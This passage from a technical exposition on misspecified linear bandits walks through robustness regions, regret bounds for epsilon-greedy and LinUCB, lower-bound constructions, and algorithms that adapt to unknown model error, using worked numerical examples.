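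The same geometry applies to the output layer of a language model. Each word has a fixed vector, the network computes a θ from the preceding text, and the word with the largest inner product gets the highest probability. Demeter and colleagues proved in *Stolen Probability* (2020) that if a word's vector lies inside the convex hull, some word on the hull is always at least as probable. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for words that can never have the highest probability, using linear programming for the cases a faster search left open. They found such words in 13 of the translation models, and all of the words were rare and noisy vocabulary entries. The output layers had between 256 and 1,024 dimensions. Interior points are a more serious concern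 in a bandit with many arms and only a handful of features.

### What the test costs

The number of basic solutions is at most "K choose d", the number of ways to pick d arms out of K. This upper bound is 3 in the example, 15,504 for 20 arms with 5 features, and about 17 trillion for 100 arms with 10 features. Checking each solution requires solving d equations and comparing K predictions. One basic solution that ranks the wrong arm first shows that an instance is not robust, but proving robustness this way requires checking them all.

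The more basic obstacle is that the test requires the true mean rewards, and anyone who knows those already knows the best arm. Partial knowledge helps a little. If every reward in the triangle example lies strictly between 5 and 15, then μ₂ is less than 3μ₁, so whenever arm 2 is best, the model ranks it first under every sampling distribution. But these bounds aren't enough to determine whether arm 2 is best. Banerjee and Gopalan say they are not trying to offer a way to construct better features or algorithms.

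### Models built around the ranking

The definition of the robust region also applies to nonlinear models, but the finite test does not. Banerjee and Gopalan construct nonlinear model classes for which almost every instance is robust.

With two arms, their class contains all pairs of predictions that differ by exactly η, a small fixed amount. If the rewards are 20 and 3, η is 1 and both arms have equal data, the fit predicts 12 and 11. Both predictions are off by 8, and the errors grow without limit as the rewards move further apart. The order is still correct, because the best pair with arm 1 ahead fits the data better than the best pair with arm 2 ahead. The fit orders the arms correctly for all rewards except exact ties, as long as both arms have some data.

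In a plot of the two predictions, the class forms two lines, one on each side of the diagonal, which Banerjee and Gopalan describe as a tube. With more arms, a tube consists of a common level for all arms plus deviations that sum to zero and have a fixed overall size η. They later use the tube in a two-stage decision problem where the data are spread evenly over the actions. This even spread makes the fitted deviations proportional to the true ones, so the whole ranking is correct.

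Uneven data can make the model rank the wrong arm first. For small η, the fitted deviation of arm i is roughly proportional to α_i(μ_i − μ̄), where μ̄ is the average reward in the data. If the rewards are (10, 9, 0) and the shares α_i are 10%, 50% and 40%, then μ̄ is 5.5 and the three products are 0.45, 1.75 and −2.2, so the model ranks arm 2 above arm 1. Playing arm 2 more does not correct the mistake. The tube's near-universal robustness with two arms therefore does not extend to three.

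For more arms, Banerjee and Gopalan use a different class, made up of every list of predictions whose top arm leads the runner-up by exactly η. They prove that the fit ranks the best arm first whenever its true lead is more than η. On a straight line from the true rewards to any list in the class that puts another arm on top, the best arm's lead falls from more than η to below zero, so at some point it is exactly η. The list at that point belongs to the class, ranks the best arm first and is closer to the true rewards, so the least-squares fit cannot be the list that puts another arm on top.

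This argument requires data on every arm. If arm 3 has none, the class contains a list that matches arms 1 and 2 exactly and ranks arm 3 first. The argument also requires the lead condition. With rewards of (1, 0.9, 0), η = 0.5 and only 1% of the data from arm 3, the fit ranks arm 3 first, even though it is the worst. A smaller η makes more instances robust, but whoever chooses η doesn't know the true lead.

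These constructions are weak evidence that models used in practice are robust, because their designers built the desired property into the class by making one arm beat the others by a fixed margin in every list of predictions. The class for many arms also loses most of the benefit of a reward model, because it has K − 1 free dimensions for K arms and the agent can learn almost nothing about an untried arm from data on other arms. A table of each arm's average reward needs the same data and also identifies the best arm in every instance without a tie, but it has no misspecification.

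## Noisy rewards and changing contexts: what ε-greedy and LinUCB achieve

So far, every play of an arm has returned exactly its mean reward. When rewards are noisy, an agent fits its model to averages that differ from the means. *When are Bandits Robust to Misspecification?* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, covers this case. It proves that the regret of ε-greedy and LinUCB grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, for every instance inside the robust region. The two proofs are quite different, and only the one for LinUCB gives a reason to use a reward model.

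### A margin for noise

The least-squares estimate θ̂ depends only on the arms' average rewards m and their shares of the plays. An agent with noisy averages m therefore computes the same θ̂ as a noiseless agent with true means m and the same shares. The shares are also random and depend on earlier noise in complicated ways, but the robust region for arm k is defined so that the model ranks arm k first for any shares, as long as m lies in the region.

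So it is enough for the averages to lie in the robust region. An instance has *margin* δ if changing each reward by less than δ, up or down, leaves the reward vector in the robust region for the same arm. The averages therefore lie in the region if each is less than δ from its true mean. We have already seen that with a linear model, every instance in the region has a positive margin.

The margin δ can be much smaller than the reward gaps. For the earlier three arms with features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1), rewards of (10, 11, 9) give δ = 0.5, because errors of 0.5 in opposite directions can make arms 1 and 2 tie. With rewards of (10, 29, 9), the best arm leads by 19, but δ is only 0.25 because the region also requires μ₂ < 3μ₁. If the average rewards are 9.7, 29.2 and 9, the fit to arms 1 and 2 predicts 29.3 for arm 3 and ranks it first.

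### ε-greedy: sample every arm until its average is accurate

Banerjee and Gopalan assume noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/2. After n plays, an arm's average differs from its true mean by δ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nδ²). Bringing this bound below 1% takes 11 plays for δ = 0.5, 43 for δ = 0.25 and about 1,060 for δ = 0.05.

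The proof follows a standard analysis of ε-greedy without features. With ε_t = 1/√t, it goes like this:

1. In round t the agent plays a wrong arm either as a random trial, which has probability at most 1/√t, or because the model ranks a wrong arm first. The second can happen only if some average is off by δ or more.
2. By round t, random trials alone have given each arm about 2√t/K plays on average. Let t₀ be half of that number, roughly √t/K.
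3. The probability that a given arm has had no more than t₀ random plays is at most exp(−t₀/5), by Bernstein's inequality.
4. Combining this with the noise bound and adding up over the K arms, the probability that some average is off by δ or more is at most K·t₀·exp(−t₀/5) + (K/δ²)·exp(−2δ²t₀).

Both terms in the last step shrink so quickly that their sum over all rounds is finite, so only the random trials add regret that keeps growing. There are about 2√T random trials in T rounds, and each reduces the expected reward by the average gap over the K arms, so regret is of order √T times the largest gap. In the example with rewards (10, 11, 9), the average gap is 1, so random trials lose about 200 points in the first 10,000 rounds and 2,000 in the first million.

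Banerjee and Gopalan remark that this guarantee depends only on the gaps and not on any measure of misspecification. That is right for the √T term, but the finite sum contains δ and K and can be very large. The second term in step 4 becomes small only when √t is well above K/δ², so the proof guarantees nothing for an initial period on the order of K²/δ⁴ rounds, ignoring logarithms. With three arms and δ = 0.1, step 4 bounds the chance of a wrong first choice by 1% only after about 2.4 million rounds. Halving δ raises this to 49 million, and doubling the number of arms instead raises it to 11 million.

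Real agents will usually do much better than that. The proof counts only random plays, although the agent also learns from the arms it chooses deliberately. It also requires all K averages to be accurate, although the agent may rank the arms correctly long before then.

The argument does not require a linear model. Banerjee and Gopalan state the same theorem for any class of reward functions that an agent can fit by least squares, but they then have to assume a positive margin as well.

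### LinUCB: compare with the fit to noiseless data

This argument does not work for LinUCB, which has no random trials. LinUCB may stop playing an arm after a few unlucky rewards, and that arm's average can then stay outside the margin for a long time. The proof therefore cannot rely on individual averages.

It also can't use the standard argument for LinUCB, which needs a true θ. Banerjee and Gopalan replace the true θ with a moving target. Let θ*_t be the estimate the agent would have in round t if it had made exactly the same plays and seen no noise. The difference between the actual estimate and this one is

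θ̂_t − θ*_t = V⁻¹ Σ_s φ_a(s) η_s,

where η_s is the noise in round s, a(s) is the arm played, and V is the sum of φφᵀ over past plays. The misspecification has cancelled. It affects θ̂_t and θ*_t equally, so only noise separates them, and the standard confidence set is wide enough to contain θ*_t in every round with high probability.

Because θ*_t is a noiseless fit, it always ranks the best arm k first in the robust region, and arm k's lead can't be arbitrarily small. Let the *model gap* γ be the smallest lead that arm k has over any other arm under any basic solution. Every noiseless fit is a weighted average of basic solutions, so arm k leads by at least γ under every noiseless fit, including θ*_t.

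Suppose LinUCB plays a wrong arm a in some round t. The arm's score is φ_a·θ̂_t + c·w_a, where w_a = √(φ_aᵀV⁻¹φ_a) and c·w_a is the arm's bonus.

1. The score of arm a is at least as high as that of arm k, which is at least φ_k·θ*_t, because θ*_t is in the confidence set.
2. The score of arm a is at most φ_a·θ*_t + 2c·w_a, for the same reason.
3. Together these give γ ≤ φ_k·θ*_t − φ_a·θ*_t ≤ 2c·w_a. A wrong play is possible only while the model is still uncertain about the arm played.
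4. This uncertainty runs out. If all feature vectors have length at most 1, the squares of w over the arms played in T rounds add up to at most 2d·log(1 + T/d), so the values of w themselves add up to at most √(2dT·log(1 + T/d)).

Since c grows like √(d log T), the number of wrong plays is at most of order d√T/γ, and regret is at most of order

(largest gap / γ) · d√T,

in both cases up to logarithms. The theorem assumes that the agent starts by playing d arms with independent features, often enough for V to be well conditioned. With a ridge penalty this start is unnecessary, but the instance must then pass the longer version of the test, with the imaginary arms.

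The bound on wrong plays can be made much tighter. Banerjee and Gopalan mention that regret is logarithmic but leave the proof to the reader. Each wrong play has w² of at least γ²/(4c²) (step 3), and these squares add up to at most 2d·log(1 + T/d) (step 4). So the number of wrong plays is at most 8c²d·log(1 + T/d)/γ², which grows like d²(log T)²/γ² after substituting for c.

With two features, γ = 1, noise of standard deviation 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, the √T version allows about 43,000 wrong plays in a million rounds, and the logarithmic version allows about 1,900. ε-greedy with ε_t = 1/√t can't achieve logarithmic regret, because it makes about 2√T random trials in T rounds.

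Neither theorem contradicts the known lower bounds, under which regret grows linearly in T on some instance with a given ρ. Those bounds concern the worst instance, which both theorems exclude by assumption. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* also proves sublinear regret for LinUCB, but it assumes that the error on each arm is at most proportional to that arm's gap.

### Close to the edge of the region

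Both guarantees weaken as an instance approaches the edge of the robust region, where δ and γ go to zero. The table varies arm 2's reward, μ₂, towards 30, where the instance leaves the region.

| Rewards | Smallest gap | Largest gap | δ | γ | Largest gap ÷ γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 11, 9) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 29, 9) | 19 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 20 |
| (10, 29.9, 9) | 19.9 | 20.9 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 209 |

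The LinUCB bound is more than 100 times as large for the last instance as for the first, and the early phase of ε-greedy is 160,000 times as long based on 1/δ⁴ alone. In the last instance, the best arm is easier to identify from its rewards than in the first, so these increases come entirely from the model.

They are a poor guide to how agents behave there. Just past the edge, at (10, 31, 9), a greedy agent corrects its mistake as it did with (3, 11, 8), but faster. After the same 1,000 noiseless plays each of arms 1 and 2, it needs six plays of arm 3 instead of 75 before it stays with arm 2 for good. The bound goes to infinity at the edge because γ is a minimum over all sampling distributions, including ones that the agent's own choices quickly correct.

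At other parts of the edge, leaving the region can be harmful. If the two arms have single features 3 and 1 and rewards (20, μ₂), the instance leaves the region when μ₂ falls below zero, and we saw that a greedy agent can then get stuck on arm 2 permanently. The theorems don't distinguish between the two kinds of edge.

### One parameter vector for every context

In a contextual bandit, each pair of a context and an arm has its own feature vector, but all pairs share one θ. Data from one context therefore change the predictions in all of them. The greedy choice is right in every context only if a single θ ranks the best arm first in each one.

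The parameter vectors that do this form the intersection of the sets Θ_k for the individual contexts. An intersection of convex sets is convex, so the proof of the finite test still works. An instance is robust exactly when every basic solution lies in this intersection. A basic solution may now fit rewards from different contexts.

Banerjee and Gopalan work out an example with two contexts and three arms. The features in context 1 are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1), as before, and those in context 2 are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (6, 7). There are nine ways to choose a best arm for each context, and some θ achieves only four of them:

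- arm 1 in both contexts
- arm 2 in context 1 and arm 3 in context 2
- arm 3 in context 1 and arm 1 in context 2
- arm 3 in both contexts

Three of the other five fail because arm 2, the middle arm in context 2, can never come first there. The remaining two fail because the contexts require incompatible parameter values. For example, arm 1 comes first in context 1 only if θ₁ + θ₂ is negative, but arm 3 comes first in context 2 only if θ₁ + θ₂ is positive.

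Even when the demands are compatible, two contexts that each pass the test can fail it together. Suppose the rewards are (10, 11, 9) in context 1 and (10, 12, 14) in context 2, so arm 2 is best in context 1 and arm 3 is best in context 2. Each context passes on its own. The joint test has 13 basic solutions, and 12 of them rank the best arm first in both contexts. The exception fits arm 3 in both contexts, which gives θ = (6.125, −3.25). Its predictions in context 1 are 2.5, 8.25 and 9, so it ranks arm 3 first there instead of arm 2.

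A greedy agent that starts with one noiseless play of arm 3 in each context gets this θ. It then chooses arm 3 in both contexts and receives the rewards it predicted, so it never corrects the error and loses 2 points every time context 1 appears. If its first play in context 1 is arm 2 instead, it chooses correctly from then on. If context 1 were the only context, no data could have led the agent to rank arm 3 first. Raising the best reward in context 2 from 14 to 16 makes all 13 basic solutions correct.

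Both regret theorems extend to changing contexts. For ε-greedy, each context x must appear with some positive probability p_x, and an arm in context x collects random trials p_x times as fast as before. The rarest context therefore determines the length of the early phase, which is now of order K²/(p²δ⁴), where p is that context's probability. If that context appears 1% of the time, the guarantee takes about 10,000 times as long to become useful. This is again pessimistic, since least squares gives little weight to an average from a context that has hardly appeared. The proof cannot use this because it treats all sampling distributions alike.

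The LinUCB bound is still (largest gap / γ)·d√T, but γ is now the smallest lead in any context. The bound does not depend directly on the number of contexts or their probabilities.

### The simulations

Banerjee and Gopalan tested ε-greedy, with ε_t = 1/√t, on instances from inside the robust region. They did not run LinUCB. In the bandit experiment, they used the three arms from above, drew 10 reward vectors for which arm 2 is best, and averaged the regret over 10 trials for each vector. Regret grew sublinearly for all 10 vectors.

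The size of the misspecification error did not determine which instances had high regret. An instance with ρ = 9.02 and a largest gap of 12.07 had lower regret than one with ρ = 0.23 and a largest gap of 50.69. Two instances with the same largest gap, 12.07, had similar regret, although their ρ values were 1.03 and 9.02. In the instance with ρ = 9.02, the error exceeds the smallest gap, which is 4.83.

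The reward lost in random trials is enough to explain the first comparison. The instance with ρ = 9.02 has gaps of 0, 4.83 and 12.07, so a random trial loses 5.6 points on average. In the instance with ρ = 0.23, a random trial loses on average at least a third of 50.69, or about 17 points. ε-greedy makes the same number of random trials in both, so we would expect roughly this ordering from any agent that has identified the best arm, with or without a reward model.

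In the contextual experiments, Banerjee and Gopalan used the two contexts above and varied how often each appeared. They drew 10 instances in which arm 1 is best in both contexts and 10 in which arm 3 is best in the first context and arm 1 in the second, and again ran 10 trials of each. The pattern was the same. In one setting, an instance with ρ = 2.11 and a largest gap of 10.53 had lower regret than one with ρ = 1.58 and a largest gap of 25.26. Three instances with the same ρ of 2.11 but largest gaps of 10.53, 16.84 and 21.05 had different regret.

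These runs agree with the theorem but test it only mildly, because they include no instances outside the robust region, where the model might mislead the agent, and no agent without features. Both contextual regions also require some rewards to be negative, so they exclude every instance in which rewards are clicks or other quantities that can't be negative.

### What the reward model adds

The ε-greedy proof guarantees a correct choice once every arm's average is within δ of its true mean. But by then, an agent could choose correctly without a model by playing the arm with the highest average. The robust region for arm k contains only reward vectors in which arm k is best, so δ is at most half the smallest gap, and the best arm has the highest average whenever every average is within δ of its true mean.

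Such an agent needs no features and works on every instance with a unique best arm, robust or not. It also works with less accurate averages. For rewards of (10, 29, 9), it can tolerate errors of up to 9.5 in each average, while the proof for the reward model requires errors below 0.25. So the theorem for ε-greedy shows that a badly wrong model does no lasting harm in the robust region, but it doesn't show that using the model has any benefit.

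Without noise, playing any d arms with linearly independent features gives a basic solution, and in the robust region every basic solution ranks the best arm first. With 100 arms and 10 features, the agent can therefore find the best arm after 10 plays, probably without having tried it, while an agent without features has to try all 100. The proof doesn't show this advantage because it requires accurate averages for all K arms.

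The LinUCB theorem keeps some of the benefit of features, because its bound depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of arms, K. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan compare the two kinds of bound in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* for rewards that are linear. Regret is of order d√T with features and √(KT) for UCB, which adds a bonus to each arm's own average. Features therefore improve the bound when K is larger than d². With 10 features and 10,000 arms, the improvement is a factor of 10, ignoring constants and logarithms.

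For misspecified instances, we must include the factor of the largest gap divided by γ. If this factor is 20, as it was for (10, 29, 9), a model with 10 features improves the bound only when there are more than 40,000 arms, rather than more than 100. In the published version, Banerjee and Gopalan still claim sublinear regret for both algorithms and use bandits with large action spaces to motivate reward models. The LinUCB result could matter most for such bandits, but the ε-greedy result is weakest there because its early phase grows with K².

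An instance with many arms is also less likely to be robust, because every additional arm adds basic solutions that have to rank the best arm first. With a single positive feature per arm and positive rewards, the instance is robust only if the best arm has the largest feature. If the rewards are unrelated to the features, this happens with probability 1/K for K arms, or 1% for 100 arms. Useful features are related to the rewards, which makes robustness more likely, but a large set of arms is also likely to contain some with nearly parallel features. Suppose two arms have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.01). Fitting these two arms makes θ₂ equal to 100 times the difference between their rewards, so a departure of 0.05 from linearity in one reward changes θ₂ by 5. The test includes this fit even though it has almost no weight in the estimate of an agent that also plays other arms.

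An agent could try to achieve the better of the two bounds by testing its model first. Ghosh and colleagues proved that LinUCB can have linear regret under misspecification. They proposed an algorithm that tests whether rewards are linear and switches to a method without features if they are not. In favourable cases, the algorithm's regret is of order √T times the smaller of d and √K. But a test of linearity checks for errors in the predicted values, so with enough data it would reject the model for rewards of (10, 11, 9), where ρ is 2.83, even though every noiseless fit of that model ranks the best arm first.

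## Hard instances: small model errors with regret that keeps growing

Ghosh and colleagues proposed a test of linearity because of a negative result. Any algorithm whose regret is of order d√T on every exactly linear problem, ignoring logarithms, has regret proportional to T on some misspecified problem. LinUCB is such an algorithm, and a single arm that departs from the linear model can make regret grow in proportion to T.

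### The arm that a good linear algorithm neglects

The proof starts from a linear problem and then changes one reward. For example, the linear problem could have T = 1,000,000 rounds, d = 5 features and 5,001 arms. One arm has a mean reward of 0.5 and the other 5,000 have a mean of 0. A linear model fits all of these means, and the noise has standard deviation 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a regret bound of d√T allows a regret of 5,000.

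1. Each wrong play costs 0.5, so the algorithm makes at most 10,000 wrong plays on average.
2. There are 5,000 inferior arms, so at least one of them, say arm j, gets no more than two plays on average.
3. Raise the mean reward of arm j to 1 and leave the rest alone. Arm j is now the best arm, but the algorithm can discover this only by playing it.
4. Two noisy plays are weak evidence. By a standard inequality for comparing two noise distributions, the algorithm still has at least an 18% chance of playing arm j in no more than half of the rounds. It then loses at least 0.5 in each of 500,000 rounds.

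The expected regret on the changed problem is therefore at least 45,000, nine times the regret the algorithm is allowed on the linear problem. With 100 times as many rounds, the allowed regret on the linear problem grows by a factor of 10, while the regret on the changed problem grows by a factor of 100.

The deviation that Ghosh and colleagues describe as sparse has to exceed the gap of arm j, so it is not small. The construction also needs a number of arms that grows like √T, so each horizon T has a different hard instance. If the set of arms stayed fixed, an agent could try every arm occasionally, and the regret per round from doing so would go to zero.

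The proposed remedy is an algorithm that first picks d + 1 arms and plays each of them k times. It fits the linear model to the first d arms and uses the fit to compute an interval for the last arm's reward. It then computes a second interval from the last arm's own average. If the two intervals overlap, it plays LinUCB from then on. Otherwise it plays UCB, which ignores the features.

The test detects deviations only when they are widespread. In the example above, it would sample 6 of the 5,001 arms, so it would include arm j with a probability of about 0.1%. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that a fit to d arms mispredicts another arm by at least a fixed amount, except with a small probability β. Even then, their regret bound contains a term proportional to β·T, because the algorithm tests once and never revises the result.

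They also tried it on ratings of search results from Yahoo, which they grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. The average rating was 1.13, and the error of a linear fit was 0.15 on average and 0.67 at worst. LinUCB had higher regret than UCB on these data. The algorithm correctly chose UCB when it played each test arm 70 times, which took 3,570 rounds, but it chose LinUCB when it played each one 10 times.

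### Hiding a good arm behind small errors

Small errors on many arms can cause as much regret as a large error on one. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL with a Generative Model* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows this by adapting an argument that Du and colleagues made about reinforcement learning earlier that year.

Suppose that all feature vectors have length 1 and that the inner product of any two different vectors lies between −c and c. If c is 0, the vectors are orthogonal, so there can be at most d of them, where d is the number of features. If c is positive, there can be many more, about exp(dc²/8), which is exponential in d.

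Now let one arm i have reward h and all others reward 0. The parameter vector θ = h·φ_i predicts exactly h for arm i and a value between −hc and hc for every other arm, so the misspecification error ρ is at most hc. This bound holds for any choice of i, and an agent that knows the features and ρ still cannot tell which arm is i. Every other arm gives reward 0, so the agent has to try arms until it finds i. Even without noise, this takes (K + 1)/2 trials on average for K arms.

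For d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the theorems give these numbers:

| Acceptable shortfall from the best arm | Trials |
|---|---|
| just over 0.01 | at least 118,000 for some features |
| 0.0125 | at least 1,400 for some features |
| 0.015 | at least 122 for some features |
| 0.02 | at least 11 for some features |
| just over 0.303 | at most 626 for any features |

Finding an arm within ρ of the best takes an enormous number of pulls, but that number falls very quickly as the agent accepts a slightly larger gap. For gaps between 0.02 and 0.303, the theorems' constants are too loose to settle how many pulls are needed. The hidden arm's possible lead does grow like √d, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features and a million arms, the lead can be 0.095 when ρ is only 0.01.

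### Why an arm within about ρ√d is cheap to find

The last row of the table comes from choosing the data well. Let θ° be the parameter vector that attains ρ, and let e_a be its error on arm a, so that e_a lies between −ρ and ρ. If the agent gives arm a a share α_a of its plays and there is no noise, the least-squares estimate satisfies, for any arm b,

φ_b·(θ̂ − θ°) = Σ_a α_a e_a (φ_bᵀM⁻¹φ_a), where M = Σ_a α_a φ_aφ_aᵀ.

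If we replace each e_a by its largest possible size and apply Jensen's inequality, the right-hand side is at most ρ·√(φ_bᵀM⁻¹φ_b). The square root is the factor by which the sampling distribution can amplify the model's errors.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that some sampling distribution keeps φ_bᵀM⁻¹φ_b at or below d for every arm b. Keeping it at or below 2d requires sampling at most 4d·log log d + 16 different arms, which is 626 for d = 100. Every prediction is then within ρ(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward, so the true reward of the arm with the highest prediction is within 2ρ(1 + √(2d)) of the best arm's. This gives the 0.303 in the table, regardless of the total number of arms.

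With three arms whose features are (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1), a model's error depends heavily on which arms it is fitted to. If the rewards are (3, 11, 8), ρ is 5/6. A model fitted to arms 1 and 2 mispredicts arm 3 by 5, or six times ρ, while one fitted to arms 2 and 3 mispredicts arm 1 by only 1.67, or twice ρ. These factors of 6 and 2 are the worst possible for the two pairs. They depend only on the features, so an agent can work out in advance that arms 2 and 3 are the better pair to try.

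The factor √d does not arise in ordinary supervised learning. Lattimore and colleagues point out that new cases there come from the same distribution as the data, and the average squared error is of order d/n + ρ² after n observations. A bandit agent chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward, which may be one of the few arms where the error is large.

For noisy rewards they use an elimination algorithm. In each phase it computes a good sampling distribution for the remaining arms, plays them in those proportions, fits the model and drops every arm whose prediction is clearly below the highest. Then it doubles the length of the phase. It may drop the best arm, but an arm not much worse always survives. The regret is at most of order

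√(dT·log(KT)) + ρ√d·T·log T.

With d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the second term allows a loss of about 0.1 per round, before constants and the logarithm.

Their matching lower bound uses the hidden arm. The bound grows in proportion to T only while the agent is still searching for that arm, so, as with Ghosh and colleagues, linear growth over a long horizon requires many arms. If there are at least as many arms as rounds, the search lasts the whole horizon. With 10,000 arms and the same d and ρ, the hidden arm is better than the others by 0.0116, and the agent loses about 58 points in total before it can settle on that arm for the remaining rounds.

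Later work has not removed the ρ√d·T term. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* lists several settings where it is unavoidable in the worst case. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) gives a bound for contexts that follow a Markov chain, which includes the same term multiplied by a logarithm.

The threshold also appears when the aim is to find a set of good arms instead of one. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find every arm within ε of the best, as a drug company might when choosing compounds for further testing. Its guarantee requires that no arm's reward lie within 2ρ√d of the cut-off. This distance is 0.2 when d = 100 and ρ = 0.01. If the nearest arm is 0.3 from the cut-off, the main term of the paper's bound on the number of samples is nine times what it would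 be for an exactly linear model. The paper also shows that once the allowed model error is large enough, the lower bound on the number of samples is the same as it would be without features.

### When the agent does not know ρ

LinUCB doesn't achieve the ρ√d·T bound when contexts change. Lattimore and colleagues construct a problem with two features in which LinUCB's regret grows by 1/2 per round, even when ρ is arbitrarily small.

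In the first half of the rounds, the agent has only one action available, whose features alternate between (ρ, 0) and (0, ρ). The linear part of the reward has θ = (1/2, −1/2), which predicts rewards of ρ/2 and −ρ/2. The actual rewards are −ρ/2 and ρ/2, so each prediction is off by ρ. Least squares therefore estimates θ as (−1/2, 1/2), with both signs reversed. In the second half, the agent chooses between an action with features (2, 1) and reward 1/2 and an action with features (0, 0) and reward 0. The fitted model predicts −1/2 for the first and 0 for the second, so LinUCB chooses the second. Because that action's features are zero, playing it doesn't change the estimate.

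The error is tiny compared with the later rewards but as large as the accompanying features, so it changes θ by one unit. A small ρ delays the failure because LinUCB's bonus has to shrink first, which takes tens of millions of rounds when ρ = 0.01.

Lattimore and colleagues repair LinUCB by adding ρ·Σ_s |φᵀV⁻¹φ_s| to each action's score, where the sum runs over past plays. This term is the most that errors of size ρ could have moved the prediction. In the example, it adds about 3 to the score of (2, 1), so the agent tries that action. The repaired algorithm's regret is at most of order d√T·log T + ρT√(d·log T), but the algorithm requires ρ as an input. They left open whether an algorithm could do as well without being given ρ.

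Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, answered that it can. Their basic algorithm chooses at random and gives an action less probability the further its predicted reward falls behind. A learning rate controls how sharply the probability drops, and its best value depends on ρ, because an agent with a worse model should explore more. They saw no way to estimate ρ from the data. Instead they run several copies of the algorithm, each tuned to a different error level, under a master algorithm that learns which copy earns the most. For linear models the regret is at most of order

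d√T·log T + ρ̄√d·T.

Here ρ̄ is an average version of ρ. For a fixed θ, we find the largest error among the actions available in each round and compute the root mean square of these errors over all rounds. The smallest value that any θ achieves is ρ̄. It is never larger than ρ, and it can be much smaller if the model fits badly only in rare contexts.

This bound adapts to the model error but still includes the loss it causes. With d = 100 and ρ̄ = 0.01, the two terms are equal after about a million rounds, ignoring the logarithm and constants. After that, more experience hardly lowers the bound on loss per round.

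Li, Ma and colleagues write that improvement is impossible when the misspecification is unknown. This is consistent with the result above because their algorithm has a different task. It has to stop and certify its set of arms, and without a limit on the error it cannot determine when the evidence is sufficient. An agent that minimizes regret never certifies anything, so its regret bound can worsen as the error grows. Even so, Zhu (2023) proved in *Interactive Machine Learning* that adapting to a problem's unknown complexity while minimizing regret incurs a polynomial factor, compared with only a logarithmic one in supervised learning.

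### Choices that depend on early luck

Regret can also grow because the agent's choices and its estimate reinforce each other, as they did for the agent stuck on the worse of two arms. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) gives a contextual example with LinUCB.

In Guo and Xu's example, the context x is −4 or 1 with equal probability. Arm A has a mean reward of 1/2 and arm B has a mean reward of 1/12 in both contexts, so A is always better. The agent models each arm's reward as x times a slope specific to that arm, with no intercept. Guo and Xu ran LinUCB 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, keeping every choice probability at 0.01 or above. The estimated slopes and the choice probabilities formed two separate clusters.

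The revised version of the paper (Guo and Xu, 2026) traces the clusters to two self-reinforcing states, which we can calculate. If an arm has constant reward r and a share q of its plays happen at x = −4, its least-squares slope is

r(1 − 5q) / (1 + 15q).

An arm's slope is close to r if the agent plays it mostly at x = 1, and close to −r/4 if mostly at x = −4. The model predicts a higher reward for the arm with the larger slope at x = 1 and for the arm with the smaller slope at x = −4. So if an arm gets the larger slope early on, the agent keeps playing it at x = 1, which keeps its slope larger. In one state the slopes are about 0.41 for A and −0.02 for B, and in the other they are about −0.12 for A and 0.07 for B.

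In both states the agent plays B in half of all rounds and loses an average of about 0.21 per round. Guo and Xu focus less on this loss than on what researchers can conclude from the data. Two identical experiments can end with different policies, and the usual confidence intervals fail because the estimates don't follow a normal distribution.

The 2025 version proves that choice probabilities converge if the agent's estimate converges and its decision rule is continuous at the limit. The doctor from the first section fails the second condition, because his estimate converges to zero, where his choice jumps from one dose to the other.

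Guo and Xu therefore recommend smoother rules, such as *Boltzmann exploration*, which plays each arm with probability proportional to exp(prediction/τ). A high temperature τ makes the probabilities change slowly with the predictions. They prove that the choices settle if τ is high enough, but for the example above, with a floor of 0.01, their sufficient condition requires τ above 1.7 million even without noise. At that temperature, the agent would choose almost uniformly at random and again play B about half the time. A lower temperature may well be enough in practice.

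Another remedy is to weight each observation by one over the probability of the choice that produced it. The agent's choices then no longer affect the limit of the estimate, so every run approaches the same slopes, −0.088 for A and −0.015 for B. With these slopes, the agent settles on A at x = −4 and on B at x = 1, which is still wrong half the time.

In this example, the simplest and best remedy is to ignore the context and keep one average reward per arm. An agent that does this soon finds that A is better. Adding an intercept to the model would also work, because each arm's reward is constant. Guo and Xu show in the 2026 version that agents that ignore the context remain stable even if exploration fades over time, and that their regret against the best fixed arm is sublinear. But when the best arm varies with the context, these agents keep losing reward compared with the best policy that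 uses the context.

### Two reward vectors within ρ of each other

These lower bounds concern the worst instances, which the theorems for the robust region exclude. A hard instance can have the same nearly orthogonal features as an easy one and differ from it by at most ρ in each reward. In the easy instance, the rewards are exactly the predictions of θ = h·φ_i. Without noise, any d plays of arms with linearly independent features determine θ and therefore the best arm. In the hard instance, arm i still has reward h, but the small rewards of all the other arms are replaced by 0. If d such plays miss arm i, they give θ̂ = 0, which predicts the same reward for every arm, so the agent has to search for arm i.

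The second vector lies outside the robust region for the same reason, since a fit that leaves out arm i doesn't rank arm i first. The changed problem of Ghosh and colleagues is also outside, because a fit without arm j ranks the old best arm first. Inside the region, every such fit ranks the best arm first, so the learner can't miss it in this way.

The worst-case bound can be just as misleading when it is too pessimistic. For rewards of (10, 11, 9) in the three-arm example, ρ√d is about 4 points per round. This is twice the largest gap, so the bound gives no useful guarantee, yet the number of wrong plays LinUCB makes grows only logarithmically.

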